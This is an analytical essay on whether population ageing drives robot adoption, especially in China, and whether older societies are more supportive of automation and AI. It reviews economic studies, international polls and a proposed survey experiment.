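The ageing explanation depends partly on the claim that ageing makes firms automate. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) sets out how this would happen and tests it across 60 countries. It finds that countries with faster ageing adopted more industrial robots.

### From fewer young workers to more robots

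The theory divides an industry's work into production tasks, such as welding and assembly, and service tasks, such as bookkeeping and sales. Production tasks need strength and dexterity, so in the model people aged 21 to 55 do all of them and older people do all the service tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the younger group "middle-aged", although it includes people in their twenties. Real careers do not change so abruptly, but in American census data the ratio of blue-collar workers to office and service workers falls sharply from about age 50 or 55.

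If *L* is the number of middle-aged workers and *S* the number of older ones, the share of older workers is:

φ = *S* / (*L* + *S*)

Ageing means that φ rises. Firms then compete for fewer production workers, whose wage, *W*, goes up. Older workers become more plentiful, so their wage, *V*, goes down. Where a suitable machine exists, a firm will use it if:

*W* / *A* > *P*

*P* is the yearly cost of the machine, and *A* is one worker's output divided by one machine's. *W* / *A* is therefore the cost of paying people to produce as much as the machine does.

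Suppose a robot welds as much as two people, so *A* is 0.5. It costs 900,000 yuan and lasts 12 years, or 75,000 yuan a year. Interest, power and maintenance add 55,000, bringing the yearly cost to 130,000 yuan. If welders earn 60,000 yuan a year, two cost 120,000, so the firm keeps its welders. If many welders in the district retire and the wage rises by 10% to 66,000 yuan, two cost 132,000 and the robot becomes cheaper.

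Higher wages also give inventors more reason to develop new machines, because firms save more by using them. Ageing therefore increases both the number of tasks that machines can do and the number of machines that firms buy. In the model, the extra machines can slow the rise in production workers' wages but cannot reverse it.

### What the comparison of countries found

Acemoglu and Restrepo used the IFR's robot counts from 1993 to 2014 to estimate this equation:

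yearly increase in robots per 1,000 industrial workers = β × ageing + other factors + error

The study measured ageing as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55, using forecasts for the later years. A robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm buying one in 2014 had reason to consider who would be available to work in the 2020s. The study also controlled for factors including region, income, population and schooling.

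The main estimate of β was 0.73. The ratio of older to middle-aged people was due to rise by about 20 percentage points more in Germany than in the United States, which implies 0.73 × 0.20 = 0.15 more robots per 1,000 workers each year. Over 21 years that adds up to about three robots per 1,000 workers, or half the difference in adoption between the two countries.

Ageing alone accounted for 35% of the variation in robot adoption among countries. This means that predicting each country's adoption from its ageing would give squared errors 35% smaller in total than guessing the average for every country. Most of the variation has to do with other factors, and the figure does not mean that ageing caused 35% of the world's robots.

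Ageing and robot use could be linked even if ageing does not cause automation. For example, a country with a booming car industry might attract young immigrants and so age more slowly. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated the estimate using only the ageing predicted by birth rates between 1950 and 1984, because parents in those years were not basing their decisions on robots. The new estimate, 0.78, was almost the same as the first. They also found that ageing went with more imports of several other kinds of automated industrial machinery, but not of computers or vending machines. If older societies simply liked new technology, they should have imported more of those too.

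The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. NBER's *Automation Can Be a Response to an Aging Workforce* (2018) summarises an earlier version of the research, in which ageing explained 25% of the robot gap between Germany and the United States. The main estimate in the published article is 50%, or about 80% when countries with more manufacturing are given more weight. Japan, a common example of an ageing country with many robots, is left out of the main comparison because the IFR changed how it counted robots there.

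Acemoglu and Restrepo found that, after accounting for the mix of ages, growth or decline in the total population made no difference to robot adoption. A shrinking population, such as China's, is therefore not in itself a reason to automate. The incentive arises when people of the ages that do production work become scarce relative to older people. Later retirement may do little to ease this scarcity, because 61-year-olds who keep working are unlikely to move into production jobs such as welding.

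### Tests within the United States and across industries

The same pattern appeared within the United States, though the evidence is more fragile. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the mainland into 722 commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. They had no count of robots in each zone, so they checked whether the zone had any robot integrators, firms that install and maintain robots for local factories. An extra ten percentage points of ageing between 1990 and 2015 raised a zone's chance of having an integrator by 6.45 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 20%.

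That estimate again relied on old birth rates. With actual ageing, the effect was only about 1.5 points and could have been chance. The two estimates may differ because young people move to places where industry is doing well, which keeps those places young and hides the link between ageing and automation. This explanation is reasonable, but the American result still depends heavily on the birth-rate method.

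The comparison of industries is more convincing because it tests why ageing is linked to automation, not just whether it is. If firms buy robots because production workers are scarce, ageing should increase robot adoption most in industries that rely heavily on workers under 56. Data from 19 industries in 58 countries fit this prediction. An additional 10 points of ageing was associated with 0.25 more robots installed per 1,000 workers each year in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, which rely heavily on these workers, but only 0.05 more in textiles. The effect was also larger in industries where robots could do more of the work.

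### Why productivity could rise or fall

Ageing changes output per worker in two ways, and the model does not determine which is larger. Leaving out a constant, the effect is:

*V* − *W* + *P* × (change in machines per worker)

In the model, wages reflect how much people produce. If younger workers, who work in production, earn 60,000 yuan and older workers earn 50,000, each person who moves from the younger group to the older one reduces output by 10,000 yuan. If firms respond by adding machines that produce 4,000 yuan of output, the economy still loses 6,000, but if the machines produce 15,000, it gains 5,000. New inventions make a gain more likely but don't guarantee it.

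The data are also ambiguous. In 24 countries between 1995 and 2007, a ten-point increase in ageing was associated with 1.9% lower output per worker, but the margin of error was far larger than the estimate. Industries that could automate easily did much better than those that could not. Workers' share of industrial income also fell in ageing countries. Robots could therefore make up for a shortage of workers while bringing little benefit to those still working, which weakens the idea that ageing makes automation in the whole population's interest.

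### Filling vacancies and replacing workers

The reason a firm automates could affect how its workers feel about automation. Suppose five of a factory's 100 production workers retire and nobody applies for their jobs. If robots take over the work, the factory keeps running and nobody loses a wage. If the factory instead dismisses five people because robots are cheaper, those five lose their incomes. In an intermediate case, five workers retire and the factory installs robots even though it has plenty of applicants. It dismisses nobody, but five people who wanted the jobs do not get them.

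Acemoglu suggests that robots in Germany did more to make up for absent workers, while robots in the United States did more to displace people (Dizikes, 2021, *Companies' adoption of robots is partly due to shortages in middle-aged labor*). He calls this a "potential explanation" for why workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea fared better than American workers, although their countries invested more in robots.

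The model supports part of this. When a country develops and buys robots because its own population is ageing, a shortage of workers has already pushed wages up. A country that is ageing less can import the same robots, and its firms may use them to replace workers who were not scarce, so wages there can fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that robots in the United States reduced employment and pay mainly among people in mid-career, aged 35 to 54.

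Later research on Germany fits the suggestion fairly well. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* that robots reduced manufacturing jobs there, but that new service jobs made up for the loss. Existing workers in the affected factories tended to stay and take on new tasks, while young people starting out found fewer factory jobs. But German workers also have works councils and strong unions, which could protect existing staff even without a labour shortage.

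In Japan, a labour shortage is not needed to explain why workers did well when firms automated. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots and Employment*, found that employment rose in Japanese industries and regions where robots became cheaper. Firms there bought more robots because the price fell. Cheaper production may then have let them sell more and hire more people. If so, the outcome for workers depends on how much a firm can grow as well as on why it automated.

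*Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?* (Ma, Yu and Zhang, 2025) found a similar result in China, where robots helped to offset job losses when export growth slowed. For an average export slowdown, employment was about 0.16 percentage points better in areas with many new robots than in areas with few. The robots may have saved jobs by keeping factories competitive.

Giuntella and colleagues found losses of jobs and hourly pay in Chinese cities, but their method deliberately left out robots that firms bought because of local labour shortages. Their result therefore does not contradict Acemoglu's suggestion, even though China is ageing, because it covers the kind of adoption that should be harmful according to the theory. A better test would compare workers at similar Chinese firms, some of which bought robots after failing to fill vacancies and some of which had plenty of applicants.

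### Which Chinese firms buy robots

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,115 manufacturers in Guangdong and the inland province of Hubei for *The Rise of Robots in China*. They chose the firms at random from an official census, and 84% of eligible firms took part, so the sample is better than most. In 2015, 8.6% of the firms used robots. The table shows how the likelihood of using robots differed between firms in the same industry and province.

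| Characteristic of the firm | Difference in chance of using robots (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| More workers | +8.3 | 1.0 |
| Higher wages | +3.1 | 1.4 |
| More workers leaving voluntarily | +2.7 | 1.3 |
| Chief executive in the Communist Party | +2.4 | 1.8 |
| Exports its products | +2.3 | 1.9 |
| More manual work | +1.5 | 0.7 |
| State-owned | −4.2 | 2.5 |

"More" and "higher" mean one standard deviation above the average. All the rows except the first also adjust for the firm's size and equipment. A difference of at least twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences for exporters, state ownership and party membership are smaller than that, so those results are uncertain.

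High wages and high turnover are both associated with robot use, as the theory would predict if workers were scarce. But the scarcity came largely from people changing jobs. On average, 31% of a firm's workforce left voluntarily each year, and most workers who explained why they had left their previous job said they had found a better one or wanted to look for one. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether firms with older workers, or in districts with older populations, bought more robots.

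Firms with robots had no more dismissals or other involuntary departures than firms without them. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that robots had displaced few workers, but the evidence is weak because, as Wu and Sun found, high turnover lets firms shrink without dismissals.

Researchers who interviewed employers and employees found little nervousness about robots. They suggest that high turnover and the lack of strong, independent unions may be part of the reason workers tolerate robots, and neither explanation requires an ageing population.

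### Labour costs and robots in China

*Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China* (Fan, Hu and Tang, 2021) tests more directly whether expensive labour makes Chinese firms automate. It compares neighbouring cities on either side of a provincial border. Such cities tend to have similar economies but can have different minimum wages, so a difference in robot purchases is more likely to be due to the minimum wage.

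Between 2004 and 2007, the minimum wage made almost no difference to robot adoption in China. Fan and colleagues report that between 2008 and 2012, a 10% higher minimum wage raised a firm's chance of adopting robots by 0.11 percentage points. That is only 11 more firms in every 10,000, at a time when very few Chinese firms imported robots. Using the same kind of comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar effect in the United States, where a 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Minimum wage hikes and robots*, 2026).

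*The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China* (Freeman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that higher minimum wages led Chinese firms to adopt robots, especially large firms and those with a lot of routine or labour-intensive work. An earlier version (Freeman, 2020) estimated that one robot replaces about 15 workers, yet firms that used robots employed more people. Both can be true if a firm grows enough. For example, two robots might do the work of 30 people in a factory of 300, while lower costs bring in orders that require 50 more workers.

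These studies support the theory's claim that higher wages lead to the use of more robots. They do not test its earlier claim that ageing raises wages, because officials set minimum wages and can raise them as easily in a young city as in an old one.

The timing suggests that ageing was not the main reason Chinese wages rose in the years when robots first spread. According to Cheng and colleagues, manufacturing wages grew by 9.7% a year after inflation between 2005 and 2016, so they almost tripled. But the number of people aged 15 to 64 kept growing until 2015, although more and more slowly.

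### Do older Chinese cities use more robots?

The most direct study of local ageing in China found no sign that ageing increased automation. In *Aging in a Dual Economy*, Ge, Zhang and Zhou (2023) studied changes between 2000 and 2015 in 296 prefectures, administrative areas that usually consist of a city and the surrounding countryside. They measured ageing among people with a local urban hukou (household registration), using the same age groups as Acemoglu and Restrepo. To separate ageing from local economic conditions, they predicted ageing from earlier age structures and from the fines and bonuses that provinces had used to enforce birth limits.

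Prefectures where the urban population aged faster gained no more robots than others, and perhaps slightly fewer. The reason seems to be migration. A one-standard-deviation increase in urban ageing raised the inflow of workers aged 21 to 55 by about 25%, and the response was strongest among young, less skilled people from the countryside. Factories in ageing cities could hire these migrants, so they had less need for machines. The villages that lost these workers bought more farm machinery, so urban ageing led to automation on farms.

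The robot measure in this study has a serious weakness. Ge and colleagues had no count of robots in each prefecture, so they estimated it from national figures for each industry and the local mix of industries. Two cities with the same share of workers in car plants get the same figure, even if the plants in the older city bought twice as many robots. The method could therefore miss the response that the theory predicts. However, Ge and colleagues also measured local firms' equipment per worker and machinery imports directly, and again found little sign of an effect.

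Comparing cities could also hide a nationwide effect of ageing. If one city ages and migrants move there from another, wages may rise in both until they are about equal. Firms in both cities would then have the same reason to buy robots, so comparing the cities would show no effect of ageing, even if ageing had caused every purchase.

A study of Chinese industries reached the opposite conclusion. *Impact of population ageing on the application of industrial robots* (Zhao, Said and colleagues, 2024) found that ageing significantly increased their use of robots between 2006 and 2021 by making labour more expensive. The effect was clearer after 2012, and stronger in low- and medium-technology industries than in high-technology ones. Subsidies and robot technology also changed greatly over those years, which makes the effect of ageing hard to isolate.

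The two studies may both be right about their own periods. In the 2000s, Chinese cities could draw on a large reserve of young villagers. By 2015, according to Ge and colleagues, more than half of farm workers were at least 45, and fewer than 6% of workers outside farming were over 55. With fewer young people left in the villages, ageing cities can no longer rely on migrants to replace their workers. Ageing could therefore have become a real cause of automation in China only in the past decade, and most of the good data are from before then.

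### Subsidies, exports and cheaper robots

Subsidies are the main rival to ageing as an explanation for robot adoption. *How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?* (Ma, 2024) identified 244 Chinese city policies that subsidised firms' purchases of industrial robots, and compared cities before and after the policies began. Robot patent applications rose by about 14%, and the number of robot makers by 30%. Ma used these measures because no direct count of robots by city was available and many of the subsidies favoured local products.

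The subsidies mostly helped large manufacturers, which increased their employment by 5.8%, while the number of new manufacturing firms fell by 14%. Using an economic model fitted to Chinese industry, Ma estimated that a 20% subsidy would increase demand for robots by 65%. If the model's prediction is even roughly right, subsidies could have had a bigger effect over a few years than gradual ageing.

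Cheng and colleagues found a smaller role for subsidies. Only 15% of the robot users in their survey, about 14 firms, had received a subsidy for their robots. But their data are from 2015, the year the government launched Made in China 2025, and they did not count support for the companies that make robots. In 2016, subsidies made up 40% of the net profits of four listed Chinese robot makers, which may have let them charge less. Subsidies are also hard to separate completely from ageing, since officials may offer them partly because they worry about future labour shortages.

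Export demand has less support as an explanation. Exporters and firms with growing sales were slightly more likely to use robots, but both differences could be due to chance. Exports may still have mattered indirectly, by helping to make China the largest producer of electronics, an industry where robots are useful everywhere.

Cheaper and better robots probably explain much of the adoption. In the welding example, cutting the robot's yearly cost from 130,000 yuan to 118,000 has the same effect as the 10% pay rise, even if no welder retires. Carmakers had about 45% of the robots in manufacturing both in China and worldwide, and electronics firms had about a quarter. Clothing factories also have ageing workers, but robots are still rare there, so adoption seems to depend more on what robots can do well than on where workers are scarcest.

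The Yicai Global column *Can Robots Help Mitigate China's Demographic Decline?* argues that demographics must be important because China uses far more robots than its wages would justify. Chinese production workers earn about half as much as American ones. The IFR's corrected figures remove much of this apparent excess, because they show that China has fewer robots per manufacturing worker than the United States.

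Rising wages, falling robot costs and subsidies together can explain most of China's robot boom up to 2015. Ageing probably contributed by slowing workforce growth, and it may be contributing more now. The international evidence makes it likely that ageing encourages automation in general, but the Chinese evidence is too mixed to show that it is the main cause there.

### Does the theory apply to office work?

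The theory is about production workers, and it could predict the opposite for offices. In the model, ageing makes people who do service tasks more plentiful and lowers their wage. If a machine could do those tasks, firms would have less reason to buy it as the population aged. Acemoglu and Restrepo did not include such machines, and they wrote in 2021 that there was little research on automating work outside production. They found that ageing countries did not import more computers or produce a larger share of patents related to software.

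Few people over 55 in China work outside farming, so the assumption that older people do office work fits the country poorly. Ageing will eventually reduce the number of office workers as today's retire, but for now the supply of graduates is growing. Cheng and colleagues report that the share of China's labour force with a college education rose from 6.6% in 2005 to 18.1% in 2016, and many recent graduates cannot find office jobs. A shortage of workers is therefore not a plausible reason for Chinese companies to use AI in their offices.

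AI may also cost so little that wages hardly affect whether a company adopts it. Suppose a program costs 3,000 yuan a year and can do a quarter of the work of a clerk who earns 80,000. The company pays the clerk 20,000 yuan for that work, and would still pay 10,000 if the clerk's wage fell by half. Its decision therefore depends on whether the program does the work well enough, not on whether clerks are scarce. With the welding robot, a small change in wages was enough to change the decision.

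If this is right, ageing could explain some of the robots in Chinese factories and almost none of the AI in Chinese offices.

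## Does ageing go with public support for automation?

An ageing country may install more robots without its people welcoming them. If ageing makes people favour automation, older countries should be more positive about it than younger ones with similar incomes, and people who learn that workers are scarce should become more supportive. Few polls ask directly about support for automation, so the nearest substitutes are AI optimism and expectations about the job market.

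### Older countries are less optimistic

The table lists nine of the 32 countries in the 2026 Ipsos online poll, from highest to lowest median age. It shows each country's poll results next to its median age, which is a United Nations figure compiled in *Median Age by Country, 2026*.

| | Median age | Age rank | AI has more benefits than drawbacks | Optimism rank | Squared difference in rank | AI will be better for the job market |
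|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 50.2 | 1 | 50% | 7 | 36 | 17% |
| Italy | 48.6 | 2 | 53% | 6 | 16 | 25% |
| South Korea | 46.2 | 3 | 67% | 5 | 4 | 14% |
| Germany | 45.7 | 4 | 37% | 9 | 25 | 14% |
| Thailand | 41.0 | 5 | 74% | 4 | 1 | 45% |
| China | 40.6 | 6 | 85% | 1 | 25 | 55% |
| United States | 38.7 | 7 | 38% | 8 | 1 | 18% |
| Indonesia | 30.7 | 8 | 77% | 3 | 25 | 37% |
| India | 29.2 | 9 | 80% | 2 | 49 | 54% |

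Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is +1 if the oldest country is also the most optimistic, the second oldest the second most optimistic and so on, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. If *n* is the number of countries and *d* the difference between a country's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 182, so ρ = 1 − 1,092 / 720 = −0.52. Older countries tend to be less optimistic, which is the opposite of what the ageing explanation predicts. The correlation for the job market is −0.59. Voronoi's *AI Optimism By Median Age*, a chart covering a wider set of countries, shows a similar correlation of −0.53 between median age and excitement about AI.

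With only nine countries, however, a correlation at least as strong as −0.52, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in six even if age and optimism were unrelated.

The result also reverses among the rich countries. From oldest to youngest, they are Japan, Italy, South Korea, Germany and the United States. From most to least optimistic, they are South Korea, Italy, Japan, the United States and Germany. The squared rank differences are 4, 0, 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60 / 120 = +0.50. This fits the ageing explanation, but a random ordering of five countries would give a correlation at least this high 27 times in 120. Without the United States, the correlation falls to +0.20. For the job market, the correlation is only about +0.15 with all five countries.

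### Age, income and growth

The negative correlation comes mainly from the difference between two groups of countries. In China, India, Indonesia and Thailand, an average of 79% of people see more benefits than drawbacks, and the median age averages 35. In the five rich countries, an average of 49% see more benefits, and the median age averages 46. Anything else that differs between the groups, such as income or recent economic growth, would also correlate with optimism.

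Income may well explain why attitudes differ between countries. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* reports that in an earlier Ipsos poll, people in every country with a GDP per person below $36,000, adjusted for local prices, expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. People in richer countries were more cautious, except in Singapore. Birth rates usually fall as countries get richer, so poor countries tend to have young populations, and many also have fast-growing economies. A simple comparison of countries therefore cannot separate the effects of age, income and economic growth on people's attitudes to AI.

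Adding more countries to the comparison is of limited help in answering this question. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, used the Melbourne survey's results from 47 countries to test whether people in democracies are more sceptical of AI. They found acceptance was lower in more democratic countries, even after they accounted for respondents' average age, income, education and knowledge of AI. The pattern remained when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt.

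Democracy could therefore also explain what looks like an effect of age or income. When Kiss and Rosa-García added democracy to their equation, the gap in attitudes between emerging and advanced economies shrank by 35% to 40%. But their fullest equation has 11 explanatory variables for 47 countries, and they warn that such a small sample limits how many variables they can include. They also present their results as correlations, not as evidence that democracy causes scepticism.

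China and Britain both have a median age of about 40, although China's was just under half of Britain's in the mid-1960s, according to Our World in Data's *The median age in China has rapidly caught up*. Yet in Edelman's survey on AI, 87% of Chinese respondents trusted the technology, compared with 36% of British respondents.

China and South Korea have both aged very fast, but Koreans are far less hopeful than the Chinese about AI's effect on the job market. Inter Press Service's *Population Age Structures of Countries* (2026) reports that the median age in both countries should reach at least 50 by 2050. The pace of ageing therefore might not explain the difference between China and Britain, even though China's median age has risen by more than 20 years since the 1960s and Britain's by about five.

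Population decline does not explain the pattern either. The UN estimates that the populations of Germany and Japan are shrinking more than twice as fast as China's, yet people in both countries are far less optimistic about AI than people in China.

### Confidence in the future

Hopes for the economy may predict attitudes to AI better than age does. *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (Ipsos, 2025) provides some support for this. It found that the countries most excited about AI tended to be those most convinced that it would help their economies. But both questions were about AI, so people who liked the technology would probably have answered both favourably.

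A question that does not mention AI is a better test. In late 2025, Edelman asked people in 28 countries whether things in their country would be better for the next generation than they are today. In China and Indonesia, 56% said yes, compared with 53% in India, 36% in Thailand, 23% in South Korea, 21% in the United States, 14% in Japan and 8% in Germany and Italy. The table compares the rank correlations for this question with those for age, giving tied countries their average rank.

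| Rank correlation | AI has more benefits, nine countries | AI has more benefits, five rich countries | Better job market, nine countries | Better job market, five rich countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | −0.52 | +0.50 | −0.59 | +0.15 |
| Next generation better off | +0.88 | +0.46 | +0.72 | −0.29 |

Across the nine countries, AI optimism is much more closely correlated with confidence in the next generation's future than with population age. Among the rich countries alone, the correlation with confidence is no stronger than the one with age, so it too may mostly reflect the divide between emerging and advanced economies. Germans and Italians are equally gloomy about the next generation, but 53% of Italians see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, compared with 37% of Germans.

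Changes over time also complicate this explanation. The share of Chinese people who expect the next generation to be better off fell by 13 points in a year, according to Edelman. Chinese trust in AI rose by nine points over the two years to October 2025, a period that overlaps with that fall. If general optimism were the main reason for trust in AI, the two should have moved in the same direction.

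Ipsos' *Global Consumer Confidence Index* (2026) is another measure of economic confidence, taken in the same fortnight as the 2026 poll on AI. It combines people's views of the economy, jobs, investment and their own spending in 30 countries, though not China. Across the other eight countries in the comparison, its rank correlation with AI optimism is +0.71, compared with −0.55 for age.

In some countries, the index does not match attitudes to AI. Ipsos gives the United States a score of 50.0 and Thailand 45.5, although Thais are almost twice as likely as Americans to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI. Thailand's score had just fallen by 10.9 points in a month, the largest drop of any country, during the war between the United States and Iran. Attitudes to AI may depend on what people expect over decades and change little after one bad month.

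### Young people are calmer in older countries

Answers to a different question give the ageing explanation more support. GlobeScan's online survey of July and August 2025 asked people in 33 markets how serious a problem the dangers of AI were. The share of Generation Z who answered "very serious" was 12% in Japan, 13% in Italy, 21% in South Korea, 24% in Germany and 40% in the United States. Across these five countries, the lower the country's median age, the higher the share.

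The pattern also holds in a larger group, the 14 advanced economies that GlobeScan surveyed and that have a median age in the UN figures. The rank correlation between higher median age and lower alarm is +0.76, which would very rarely occur by chance.

But the five most alarmed of the 14 countries are the United States, Australia, Britain, Singapore and Canada, where English is widely spoken. They are also among the youngest, partly because they have admitted many immigrants. Among the other nine, the correlation is only +0.26. Young people in the five countries may be alarmed because they read the same English-language news and social media, not because their societies are young.

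People in some countries choose extreme answers more readily than people in others, which may also affect the ranking. Indians and Indonesians are among the most optimistic in the Ipsos poll, yet about 40% of Generation Z in the two countries call the dangers of AI very serious. Some of them may give strong answers whether the question is about hopes or fears.

If the pattern is real, population ageing is linked more to calm about AI than to enthusiasm for it. That calm does not extend to jobs in South Korea, where most adults expect AI to lead to fewer of them.

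### Old people and old societies

In Edelman's survey, young and old people in China trusted AI almost equally, while in Britain 59% of adults under 35 trusted it, compared with 18% of those aged 55 and over. In the United States, too, the oldest adults are the most concerned about AI. The low Japanese figure in GlobeScan's survey comes from Generation Z alone, so retired people are not the only ones in Japan who are calm about AI.

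These differences show how little an increase in the number of older people can change national opinion by itself. Suppose 40% of Britons aged 35 to 54 trust AI. If ten in every hundred adults moved into the group aged 55 and over, half from each of the younger groups, and took on its views, national trust would change by:

0.10 × 18 − 0.05 × 59 − 0.05 × 40 = −3.2 points

Trust would fall by about three points, whereas the gap between Britain and China is 51 points. The same shift in China would make almost no difference, because old and young people there give nearly the same answers.

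Older people's attitudes may also differ from younger people's mainly because older people are less familiar with AI. According to New Space Economy's summary of Pew's survey of 25 countries, younger adults in virtually every country were more likely than older ones to have heard a lot about AI. EY's *How older generations are engaging with AI* (2026) is based on a survey of 2,515 people aged 60 to 85 in 16 countries. Only 24% called themselves quite or very familiar with AI, but just 15% had no interest in engaging with it further.

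Familiarity varied widely by region, from 12% in North America to 41% across the Middle East, Africa and India. With an average of about 157 people per country, EY's survey is too small for reliable national comparisons. But its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people naturally come to dislike AI as they age. Older people who use AI regularly may be more comfortable with it than younger people who have never tried it.

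The ageing explanation applies mostly to people who still work, because it depends on a shortage of workers making them feel secure. A 35-year-old welder may welcome a factory robot because so many of his colleagues are retiring that he doesn't fear for his job. A retired welder in the same town has no job to lose, and may welcome the robot because it keeps the factory productive and the factory's taxes help to pay his pension.

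Comparing the old with the young therefore cannot test the explanation. A better test would compare workers of the same age and trade in places that are ageing at different speeds. If the explanation is right, a 35-year-old welder should worry less about robots in a district that has lost its young people than in one that keeps attracting them.

### Robots that care for older people

In elderly care, machines could help older people directly and fill in for missing workers. Japan is the best place to look for an effect of ageing on support for automation, because it expects to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040, according to Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users*. The university's researchers asked older adults, families, caregivers and developers in Japan about home-care robots.

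The survey found broad openness to robots, provided that they were safe, protected privacy and earned people's trust. Among both users and developers, people who were more open to using robots in general were also more willing to use one for care. That link is almost true by definition, since someone who dislikes all robots is unlikely to want one as a carer. The survey does not establish whether the shortage of carers made people more open to robots.

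Japanese care workers may have good reason to accept robots. Stanford University (2026) describes research on Japanese nursing homes that used regional differences in robot subsidies to separate the effect of robots from the effects of other differences between homes. Adopting robots led homes to employ 28% more care workers and made it easier to keep staff. For example, a device that helps lift patients might allow a carer with a bad back to stay in the job.

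This effect is on employment rather than opinion, but it is relevant to opinion because workers who see robots arrive without anyone losing a job have less reason to fear the next machine. Elderly care may be unusual because demand for it keeps growing, while a car plant that becomes more efficient cannot count on extra demand.

Healthy people may also be poor judges of what they would want if they needed care. In Germany, people who do not depend on care tend to view robot carers much less favourably than human ones, while people who already need care seem to mind robots less. An ageing society has more people who need care and more families who have tried to find a carer. Support for care robots could therefore rise without any rise in support for robots in factories or software in offices.

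None of these findings comes from China, where most old people live at home and relatives provide much of their care. An only child with two ageing parents and a full-time job might be eager for a care robot, but a nursing assistant from the countryside might fear losing work to it. A Chinese survey would therefore need to include both relatives and paid carers.

### Telling people that workers are scarce

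Experiments could show whether a labour shortage makes people more supportive of a proposed remedy. In Japan, researchers have mostly tested this with immigration. Facchini, Margalit and Nakata (2021) gave a large sample of Japanese people what looked like a reading comprehension test. Some randomly chosen participants read about problems that immigration could ease, such as labour shortages in certain industries or a growing number of old people who need care.

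Support for a more open immigration policy rose, depending on what people had read, and some of the texts also led people to take political action in favour of immigration. The effects were still present 10 to 12 days later. Because the information was part of a reading test, participants had less reason to guess what the researchers hoped to find and answer accordingly. Facchini and colleagues therefore provide fairly good evidence that learning about a shortage makes people more willing to accept a remedy for it.

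*Who gets in* found a similar effect with a different method. It described imaginary immigrants to people in England and Japan, varying each immigrant's skills separately from the demand for workers in their occupation. Respondents generally preferred highly skilled immigrants, but demand for workers mattered at every skill level. The public in both countries therefore responds to labour shortages when judging immigrants, though the same may not hold for automation.

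In a newer Japanese experiment, all participants read that Japan was short of workers and that foreigners were helping to fill the gap (Tokyo University of Science, 2026). A randomly chosen group also read that immigrants contribute to the healthcare system. Because both groups read about the shortage, any difference between them would come from the healthcare information, and the experiment cannot show whether the shortage itself matters.

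Evidence from outside experiments suggests that the effect of a labour shortage may not last. South China Morning Post's *More Japanese open to foreign workers as labour crunch bites* reports that support for giving more visas to skilled workers rose from 44% in 2018 to 62% in a later Asahi newspaper poll. Japan's population has kept ageing, but the Japanese have more recently become wary of foreign workers again, according to Stanford FSI's *Japan Has Become Very Cautious About Accepting Foreign Workers in Recent Years*, which attributes the change to political influences.

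People in ageing societies might accept robots more easily than immigrants, since robots bring no unfamiliar language or customs. But robots also pay no taxes and might take jobs that people want to keep. An older Pew poll, described in Entrepreneur's *How Japanese Look At the Rising Trend of Automation*, found that only 23% of Japanese people wanted more immigrants, while majorities expected growing reliance on robots and computers to cause unemployment and inequality. Many people in Japan, a well-known ageing society, seem to have been reluctant about both immigration and automation.

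Western experiments usually present automation as a threat. Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Americans how many jobs automation might eliminate, to see whether they would blame immigration and trade less. Their views did not shift in any of three studies, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). *Automation versus openness*, a set of experiments in Spain, found that the threat of automation did not increase demand for redistribution any more than the threat of globalisation did.

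In these experiments, researchers have told people that a shortage of workers is a reason to admit immigrants, and that machines are a danger to jobs. None of these experiments tested whether people support automation more when told that a shortage of workers is a reason to use machines, although this is central to the ageing explanation.

### An experiment that would test the explanation

Such an experiment would be straightforward to run in China, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Participants would read a short news story about a local factory that is installing robots. Researchers would vary the factory's reason at random:

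- Its older workers are retiring, and nobody has applied for their jobs.
- Its younger workers keep leaving for better jobs, and it cannot replace them.
- It wants to cut costs, although it has plenty of applicants.
- The story gives no reason.

Every version would need to state that the factory will not dismiss anyone. Otherwise, people who read about retirements might assume that no one will lose a job, while those who read about costs might imagine layoffs, and the experiment would measure fear of layoffs. In another set of stories, the factory could dismiss 20 workers in every version, to test whether the reason still matters when people lose their jobs.

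Comparing responses to the stories about retirement and about workers leaving would separate ageing from other causes of labour shortage. This matters in China because many factories lose workers who are far from retirement age. Participants would say whether they support the robots, whether the government should subsidise them and how worried they would be if they worked at the factory. A second survey two weeks later would test whether any effect had lasted.

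Researchers would need about 1,570 people per story, or about 6,300 in each country for four stories, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. This assumes that half of the people who read the story without a reason support the robots. Detecting a five-point difference between the effects in China and Germany would take twice as many people in each country, because each country's effect is uncertain.

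The result could be misleading if most Chinese participants already thought of ageing whenever they heard about robots. Reading about ageing would then change little, even if it was the real reason for their support. Researchers could guard against this by first asking participants to explain in their own words why they think companies use robots, and to say whether their own trade has too few workers or too many. If hardly anyone in China mentioned retirement or a lack of workers, ageing would probably not be a conscious reason for their optimism.
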